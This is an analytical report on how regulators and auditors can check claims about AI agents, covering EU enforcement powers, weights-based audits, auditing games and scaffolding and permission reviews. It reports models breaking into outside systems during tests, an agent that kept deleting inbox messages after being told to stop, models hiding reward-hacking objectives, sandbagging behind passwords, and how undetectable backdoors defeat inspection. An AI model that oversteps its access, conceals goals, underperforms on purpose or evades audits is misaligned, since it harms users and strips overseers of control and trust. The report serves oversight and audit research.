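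That difference matters because the scaffolding belongs to the system. Breaches of some duties for systems, such as the transparency rules, carry fines of up to 3%. A company whose records would reveal such a breach could therefore prefer to withhold them and risk 1%, especially if it expects the AI Office to find no other evidence. The AI Office may recover its investigation costs from companies that break the rules, which narrows the difference a little. The Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7%, apply to banned practices. One such ban, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Lawmakers could apply fines of that size to unapproved action by making it a banned practice.

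In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has a prima facie finding of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer.

### What the Commission has obtained so far

In spring 2026 the Commission could only ask for access, because its power to enforce these duties did not begin until August. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities worried governments, and had limited it to selected technology partners and security companies. The Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesperson wouldn't say whether it had formally asked.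 OpenAI offered access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. Such an offer depends on the company's goodwill, and the company can attach conditions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, probably on the 24th. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date. It is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which was a Saturday. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, and Mondaq's date may come from her post.

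In the requests about safety, the Commission asked developers of advanced models how they secure the models, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them after release. It sent other requests, about copyright, to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. None of the questions that the Commission or the press has described is about which actions a system can take without a person's approval, although developers may touch on this in their answers about monitoring.

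Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". In the rules on AI systems, that label means a company doesn't have to reply. Article 91 has no such category, and a model provider has to supply what the Commission asks for. Every company answered, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so the difference hasn't mattered so far.

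The Commission had further questions after receiving the answers. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many such incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her remark that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

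If she is right, requiring companies to keep the necessary logs would help more than larger fines. The Commission had formal powers, replies from every company and mandatory incident reports, but still couldn't count the incidents. Confirming that no system took an unapproved action would be harder than counting known break-ins, since most unapproved actions have no victim to report them.

An earlier account differs on the sequence. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), links the two companies' incidents to requests that the Commission had sent by mid-October. According to the summary, the AI Office sent these requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's description suggests instead that the August requests were general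 and that the detailed questions about incidents came only in November. In both accounts, the Commission didn't consider voluntary disclosure enough.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One possible reason is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. The same exemption could limit a tool-only rule, because a developer might run an agent internally for months and describe its work as testing.

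A Commission spokesperson also mentioned OpenAI models that had used websites and communication channels although internal rules forbade it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An inspector who had demanded only those rules would have received an accurate document but been misled about how the models behaved. The Commission is now building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. Coverage up to early December 2026 describes questions and replies, but no fine or compulsory evaluation under Article 92. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

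The AI Office is also short of people. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. These teams already cover copyright, security and weapons risks. Reading the source code of even one large agent product could take several engineers weeks, so even with a right to see all of it, the Office would in practice read only samples.

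This may be one reason the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice. Dialogue costs less than an evaluation, and a provider's engineers can explain in an hour what an inspector might need a month to find. But the inspector then depends on their explanation and has to decide which parts to check.

### California, New York and the United Kingdom

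American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model that covers its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. They must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

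New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the hypothetical company with €20 billion in turnover, the larger sum is less than 1% of the EU's maximum fine for misleading the Commission about a model.

Neither law gives officials a list of access rights like Article 2's. California officials could learn from a company's report that the company intends a model for use in agents, and from an incident report that an agent did damage, but they wouldn't routinely receive the agent's source code or permissions. Companies may also redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the design of a commercial agent could easily qualify. SB 53 requires companies to describe the character of a redaction and keep the unredacted text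 for five years, so investigators would at least know what to ask for.

The United Kingdom relies on agreements with developers instead. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to demand access. Yet in spring 2026, according to The Decoder, it was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, while the Commission was still holding meetings. The institute's technical staff and established relationship with Anthropic evidently mattered more than the Commission's legal power, which hadn't yet taken effect.

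Voluntary access has a serious weakness for enforcement, because the companies most likely to break a rule can refuse it. It also tends to cover what a developer wants tested. A company may welcome government experts who look for dangerous hacking abilities before a launch, but be much less willing to let them search for unapproved actions that could lead to a fine.

### What companies publish about their agents

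Outsiders without legal powers have to work with public documents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues published in February 2026, measures how much these documents contain. The team selected 30 prominent agents and tried to fill in 45 fields for each, using public information and correspondence with the developers. The fields include the underlying model, the actions the agent can take, user controls and safety tests.

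Developers disclosed much more about abilities than about safety. For 25 of the 30 agents, the team found no internal safety results, and for 23 it found no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system and its test results. Companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but a regulator without the power to demand documents couldn't read them.

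Most of the agents ran on models from a few large companies, and the agents' developers added their own scaffolding. A system card for the underlying model describes what many products share but omits the scaffolding that determines what each product can do. Standards bodies haven't closed this gap. NIST, the American standards agency, leaves whole systems to future work in its draft AI 300-1.

### When the paper claim was false

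Documents are also reliable only if the people who write them are honest. Nate, an American start-up, offered an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website, and raised more than $40 million from investors. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices statements to investors, sued him. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors allege the founder hid this from investors and most employees.

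Nothing in Nate's descriptions of its technology pointed to the call centre. The news outlet The Information reported in 2022 that people had handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during the previous year. The evidence that mattered was who completed each purchase and how often the software did so alone. Prosecutors say that Nate had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists, so a diagram of its software could have been accurate in every detail, but an investor would have learned more from the call centre's invoices.

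Nate allegedly understated the human work involved, but a company under an approval-gated rule would have a reason to overstate it. The same records would be useful in both cases. If a broker claims that its staff reviewed 40,000 emails in March but paid them for only 20 hours of reviewing, they had an average of 1.8 seconds for each email. Working hours also appear in payroll and tax records, which the assistant's developer doesn't write and which would be risky for the broker to falsify for an AI inspection.

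## What model weights can and cannot show

An inspector who has a model's weights can run and test the model, so they rely less on the developer's word than an inspector who has only documents. The European Commission can already demand a copy of a general-purpose model's weights. It could learn a good deal from them about what the model can do, but very little about whether a system built on the model obeys a tool-only or approval-gated rule.

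### Types of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by how much of a system the auditor can see. The last column of the table below applies these categories to the insurance broker's email assistant.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | How the assistant responds in the cases tested |
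| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | How close the model came to making a tool call that it didn't make |
| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to retrain the model | What the model can do without the product around it |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Which functions the scaffolding offers, and whether its code holds an email for approval |

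Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss rare failures because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, since it balances the needs of an audit against trade secrets and privacy. They would decide on further access by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. For a tool-only rule, however, black-box access to the model alone would be a poor minimum, because an auditor could query the model repeatedly without learning which functions the broker has connected to it.

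Access has improved slowly since 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited". The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels that would define the term, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. It also notes that the code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, while the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

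In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied what auditors could use in place of access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' access, number of queries and size. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to internals was decisive for detecting that a developer had secretly reported the model's response to a different input. If a developer refuses an inspector white-box access, the inspector could therefore ask for more queries instead, but only for some kinds of question. None of the tasks involved tool use.

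### What an inspector can do with the weights

A commercial product surrounds its model with filters, standing instructions and usage limits. An inspector who loads the weights on another machine runs the model without them. The inspector also controls the entire input and can, for example, write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue, a technique known as prefilling. The model's learned tendency to refuse some requests remains, because it is stored in the weights.

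Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on chosen examples, can remove that habit too. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning would also suit Aguirre's test of whether somebody can easily make a system perform long tasks unsupervised. An inspector could train the model on a few hundred examples of office work, then measure how much longer a task it can complete.

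White-box access also allows an inspector to read activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a concept in activations, while a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features that people can often label. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tailor its advice to a user's gender and to deny knowing it. While the model was denying this, its activations contained strong signals of the user's gender, although the team says it picked the clearest examples for display.

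An inspector can also compare versions of a model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that removes the part of a model's activations that a set of reference models can account for, then searches the remainder. The researchers had planted three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. Suppressing the features they found removed the planted behaviour entirely and left matched control cases unaffected. However, they had made sure that no reference model shared the objectives, which a real inspector couldn't assume. To use such a method on the broker's assistant, the inspector would need related models or earlier versions as well as the current file.

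### Why weights settle little about a tool-only claim

A language model's weights define one calculation, which turns text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The scaffolding repeats this calculation to produce an answer. The weights file doesn't contain a password for the mail server, a timer that starts a run, a loop or an approval button.

The broker's chatbot and its overnight agent can run on the same weights file. The claim "this system takes no actions" is true of the chatbot and false of the agent, so by the same-records lemma an inspector who has only the weights must call it undecidable in both cases. Better tools for reading activations wouldn't change this, because the difference between the two systems isn't in the file. Charnock and colleagues' scheme likewise lists tools, permissions and scaffolding under information about deployment,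 separately from access to the model, and a developer would disclose the scaffolding's architecture only at the most comprehensive level.

Weights can, however, provide evidence about how a developer trained the model. Many developers add special tokens to a model's vocabulary, such as one that marks the start of a tool call. An inspector can look for these tokens in the small vocabulary file that usually comes with the weights. The inspector can then give the model a list of invented functions and see whether it picks the right one, fills in the details correctly and recovers when a call fails.

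Success on this test has more than one explanation. A capable model trained on a lot of computer code may produce good tool calls by following the instructions in the input. A developer may also have reserved special tokens and never used them. If the model used the developer's unpublished format without having seen it in the input, that would be stronger evidence that it was trained to make tool calls. But even that would show only that the model could act if someone connected it to external systems. A chatbot built on such a model can still comply fully with a tool-only rule.

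### Whether a rule could forbid training for tool use

A legislature could try to remove this readiness by forbidding developers to train models for tool use. Weights would then be much better evidence, because the rule would concern the model itself. But the ban would be hard to draft, because the working definition of tool-only allows functions that read and calculate, and a call to "search letters" has the same structure as a call to "send email". A model that has learned to make one will probably make the other if the scaffolding offers it. The ban would also make approval-gated systems worse at their permitted work, and anyone with a copy of the weights could later train the model to use tools.

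A narrower ban might cover only training on long tasks that the model completes without help. That would be closer to Aguirre's suggestion of models with limited planning ability. To enforce it, an inspector would look in the training records for:

- conversations that list functions and include calls and their results;
- practice environments, such as simulated mailboxes, browsers and command lines, in which the model acts and receives a score;
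- the scoring code, which determines whether the model earned its score by answering a question or by completing a task;
- results of internal tests on agent tasks;
- contracts and invoices from companies that sell such data and environments.

Only the highest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe would be enough. At that level, a developer breaks down the contents of its datasets and lets evaluators search them under controlled conditions, while at the lowest it only names the subjects that its fine-tuning covered. Searching the data can work when questioning the model fails. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in several models. A review of the training data found planted examples, while questioning the finished models mostly failed. But the reviewer sampled from the complete dataset, and a developer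 could withhold a dataset from an inspector. The inspector would therefore also need records of computer use that could reveal an undeclared training run.

### How well auditors find hidden properties

Hidden properties of a model matter most under an approval-gated rule. For example, a person may read a summary written by the model before approving an email. If the model has learned to write misleading summaries, it could make the approval ineffective even when the scaffolding works correctly. In experiments called auditing games, researchers plant such properties in a model and measure how well auditors find them.

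The target in Anthropic's 2025 game was a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. It had been further trained to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective without being told what it was. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the weights, because the successful team could also search the data.

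*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

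| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus prefilling with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus raw text completion with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, meaning they didn't read the model's internals. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 3.5 points or more on models with the stricter training against confession. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the agent failed to interpret it. Cywiński and colleagues also found that prefilling and similar black-box methods worked best, and that reading activations helped less. The weights are still useful because anyone who holds them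 can use prefilling and raw text completion, which ordinary products often don't allow.

*AuditBench* scores agents generously by the standards of enforcement. An agent with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as successful, but an inspector who accused a company of ten violations and was right about one would soon lose credibility. The planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between black-box success and how readily a test model stated its planted bias. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results from planted behaviours apply to behaviours that arise naturally in training.

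### Why a failed search does not prove absence

A successful demonstration proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or that it performed below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied the second possibility, known as sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

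After 160 person-hours with conversations, transcripts and probes, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three honest ones. It then received another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and got two of five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove concealment. An inspector who only wants to know what a model can do should fine-tune it before testing, whether or not anyone suspects deception. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons.

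Rare behaviour is hard to rule out even when nobody is concealing it. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 99% chance of missing the behaviour, yet a company that uses the model to process a million letters would see one failure on average. The formula holds only if the tests resemble real use. If the behaviour depends on a particular phrase that no tester thinks of, more tests of the same kind won't help. Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's internal calculations could one day provide evidence that a failure can't occur, but they acknowledge that nobody has managed this for large models.

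### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that, for some models, a search for a backdoor will fail. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x very slightly into x′ so that the classifier h reverses its decision, h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

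"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how a company could add a hidden check for a digital signature, which proves who sent a message, to any classifier. The altered classifier reverses its decision when an input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the original and altered classifiers can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, as long as nobody can forge the signatures. An inspector who reads the altered classifier's code might still notice the check.

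The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. Its main example is random Fourier features, a method that calculates cos(2π(g·x + b)) for an input x and many lists g of random numbers, then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the results. The company chooses each g so that its product with a secret key k is close to a whole number plus one half, but otherwise follows the method exactly. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn and reverses its sign, which reverses the decision. To detect this, an inspector with all the weights and training data would have to distinguish the chosen numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do so if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe.

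This proof doesn't cover the large language models in today's assistants. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer, but *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) emphasises that their white-box constructions apply only to very specific algorithms. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the main construction with ordinary software and found no detectable difference in small models, though they didn't test the hardness assumption. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that inspecting weights will reveal every backdoor, but it doesn't establish that any commercial model contains one.

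When an inspector can't verify a claim from the finished model, checking the training process could help. The inspector could supply the random numbers used in training, or require a mathematical proof that the developer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training, and that the approach is better suited to a company that only rents out computing power than to one that also designs the training.

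Limits on the system work even against an undetected backdoor. If a secret phrase in a customer's letter makes the broker's assistant output a call to "send email", no email is sent unless the scaffolding offers that function. If the function is approval-gated, a person must still approve the email, though they might not notice what is wrong with it.

### Theft, trade secrets and on-site access

Developers object that outside access could expose their most valuable property. Someone who copies the weights gets the product of an expensive training run and can remove the model's safeguards. Lesser access carries risks too. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which the probabilities a model assigns to words revealed its size and details of its design. Auditors who work for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Some companies have also disputed that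 access is necessary. Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Auditors could work on the weights without receiving a copy. The developer keeps the file on its own servers, and auditors send in programs that fine-tune the model or read its activations. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access. It needs careful design because some outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator, could let the two sides run a test without the auditor seeing the weights or the developer seeing the questions. Charnock and colleagues think these privacy tools still need to handle large calculations more efficiently, and note that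 enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

Auditors can also visit the developer. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and banks and food factories have long admitted inspectors. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire those staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that on-site evaluators may see more secrets than remote ones, often by accident. It suggests supervision, separate workspaces and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor.

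Two trials took place in 2026. In March, one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI agreed in advance to seven questions and could redact any non-public information. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to what employees have.

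A regulator that enforces a tool-only rule can avoid much of this dispute. The weights are among the hardest things for a developer to share safely, and they are poor evidence about whether a system acts. The inspector could start with the scaffolding and the list of permissions, and ask for access to the weights only if a claim concerns the model itself. Developers may also consider their scaffolding a trade secret, but an inspector can read it at the developer's office without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators examine the permissions of a developer's internal agents and test whether the agents can get around them.

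## Inspecting scaffolding and tool permissions

An inspector can learn little from model weights about whether a system takes actions, so they have to read the scaffolding and check the tool permissions. Scaffolding is ordinary code, so a programmer can trace how the model's output leads to an email or payment. Reading the code shows which actions the system could take, but not whether it took them.

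One person can review scaffolding code in detail, as Rombaut did for 13 open-source coding agents, which write and correct software, in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). Rombaut backed each claim with a file name and line number. He used AI assistants to navigate the code and checked their observations against it. The study left out Claude Code, Cursor and some other commercial products because their source code isn't public.

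### A reading order

An inspector can start with the functions the model can trigger and finish with the setting that determines when the software prompts a person. The breaches below follow from the working definitions of the two rules.

| Item | What to look for | Example of a tool-only breach | Example of an approval-gated breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callable tools | Every function that the model's output can trigger | A function that sends email | A payment function with no gate in front of it |
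| Credentials | What each account, password or key allows | An account that can delete files | A mail password that code can use without passing the gate |
| Execution environment | Where code runs, and which files and networks it can reach | Write access to the company's shared folders | A second route to the mail server |
| Loop and stopping rule | What starts a run and what ends it | A timer that starts runs, or no limit on steps | A retry that repeats a payment approved once |
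| Memory | What survives from one session to the next | A saved task that a later run resumes without a request | A stored approval that covers a new action |
| Sub-agents | Which agents the system can start, and with what rights | A sub-agent that can publish web pages | A sub-agent whose actions skip the gate |
| Approval setting | When the software waits for a person, and who can change this | An approval button for an action that the rule forbids altogether | A setting of "never ask" |

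The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The agents in Rombaut's study had between 0 and 37, but one agent may have a single function that runs any typed command, while another has separate functions for commands, tests and style checks. Aider has no callable tools but still changes files. Its model writes edits as text, and the scaffolding applies them, runs tests and prompts the model again if they fail, up to a fixed number of times. An inspector who read only Aider's tool list would wrongly conclude that it takes no actions, so the inspector has to search the code for every place where a program acts on the model's output. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) lists the likely places, including command lines, file editing, browser control, plug-ins and automated workflows.

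Credentials often allow more than a tool needs. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the flexibility that makes agents valuable also tempts developers to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. The paper proposes limiting an agent's rights at five levels: the tools it can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient or amount), the data that comes back, and the authority that passes to a sub-agent. A list of tools covers only the first level. If the insurance broker's assistant has a "search mail" function, its account may also be able to send mail, so the inspector should get a list of the account's rights from the mail system's administrator.

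An AI system may also have several ways to reach the same data. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. Removing the dedicated tool would leave the other two methods available.

An inspector checking the execution environment has to know what the isolation covers, not only that the code runs in a container. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. By default, AutoGen runs the code that a model writes in a Docker container, where the code can't directly alter the host machine but can still reach the internet.

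Seven of Rombaut's 13 agents mainly use a simple loop in which the model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The loop ends when the model signals that it is done or the budget runs out. The inspector needs to find that budget in the code, along with anything that can start the loop.

Some agents store project conventions or a user's preferences for later sessions, which makes a tool-only rule harder to draft. Read strictly, the ban on changing anything outside the session forbids even a note that a customer prefers short letters. A lawmaker could allow stored notes but require a new request from a person before each run.

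Sub-agents can hide a lack of oversight. Cihon and colleagues describe AutoGen set-ups in which one agent talks to the user and runs many others that never do. AutoGen's AutoBuild feature can create an unlimited number of sub-agents. An inspector therefore has to check each agent's tools and approval setting separately.

AutoGen's approval setting has three values: "always", "terminate" and "never". Even with "always", an agent can continue after a delay if its developer has set an automatic reply, which would breach a rule requiring approval. Claude Code has rules that allow an action, prompt the user or deny it, and the application itself enforces them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who relied on an instruction instead, telling an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began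 deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Scoring ten applications by hand

Cihon and colleagues tested whether people could rate an agent's autonomy from its code alone, without running it. This saved money and avoided the risk of harm during a test. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen on five attributes, then reached a consensus on the final scores. The team chose five of the applications for their popularity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and five that it considered significant for other reasons.

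| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Fixed tools for specific actions (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power (1) | Docker container (2) | Internet and the local machine (7) | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Developer fixes the order of steps (2) | Flexible, with a limit (5) | No limit (3) | 0.67 |
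| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa values, where 1 means perfect agreement among raters and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

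The raters scored seven of the ten applications as never consulting a user. One of the seven, Dream Team, nevertheless has a sub-agent that requires a person. GraphRAG_Ollama has one too, but the raters scored it as always consulting the user. In both applications, the sub-agents that carry out the work run without a person. An inspector enforcing an approval-gated rule would therefore learn little from a single score for a whole application.

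Agreement was lowest on actions, which matter most for a tool-only rule. Cihon and colleagues attribute this to the many ways an application can gain abilities. Whether an AutoGen agent consults a person depends largely on one parameter with three values, but its actions depend on AutoGen's own code-running setting, on functions the application's developer wrote, and on any other framework the developer added. Even AutoGen's setting is easy to misread, because the evidence for the highest score was a missing line. The scoring guide counted an application as able to run any code unless a line switched this off.

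People agree much better about a single tool when they can read its description. Yan had three people classify 120 published tools by what they do, such as read, send or delete, using each tool's name, description and input format. Their agreement was 0.88 on a related measure. In *How are AI agents used?*, 14 validators reached a kappa of 0.7 on whether a tool perceives, reasons or acts, but six experts reached only 0.3 on whether it gives narrow or general access. *AgentStripes* (2026) found a similar contrast among AI judges that rated the code of whole agents. Their agreement was 0.95 on how well the developers had specified the tools' inputs, but 0.34 on whether the tools formed a coherent set. The studies used different materials, but together they suggest that the hard parts are finding every tool and judging how much a general one allows.

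The kappa of 0.30 may also exaggerate how often the raters disagreed. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most applications belong at one level. If the raters used the levels in the same proportions as the final scores, chance would produce 68% agreement on actions, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they agreed about 78% of the time. The same estimate gives 84% agreement on human in the loop and 74% on observability. But a low kappa still casts doubt on whether inspectors can pick out a few restricted systems among many unrestricted ones, which they have to do.

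The scale also needs finer levels before anyone uses it to enforce a tool-only rule. A search function and a payment function both fall at the middle level for actions because they are fixed tools, but the rule allows only the search function.

### An automated check of 1,187 configurations

Reading code by hand is slow, so a regulator might want software to find over-privileged agents, which have permissions their tasks don't require. These permissions are a practical risk because models use them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) summarises findings from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) that models often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. The earlier paper proposes instructions and extra training to make agents prefer weaker tools. An inspector can have the unnecessary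 permissions removed instead of relying on either measure.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, collected 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Each contained a task or role and a list of granted tools. The methods under test had to flag the tools that the task didn't need, which made up 43% of the total. The score, F1, combines recall (the share of unnecessary tools that a method finds) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct):

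F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that flags every tool has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.43, so its F1 is 0.601. A scanner that combined five keyword-based rules scored 0.654, only 0.053 higher. Its recall was 0.91, which implies a precision of about 0.51, so almost half of its flags were wrong. An AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.695. On the configurations both judged, it scored 0.048 higher than the scanner, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.074.

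These totals mix very different kinds of evidence. Zhao and different colleagues reran the scanner for *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and reported its scores by source.

| Source | How the researchers decided which tools were unnecessary | Flag everything | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI agents | Two AI models had to agree | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n workflows | Two AI models had to agree | 0.154 | 0.411 |
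| MCP tool servers | Two AI models had to agree | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent security tests | Tools belonging to the simulated attacker | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent runs | Tools that the agent didn't use in one run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
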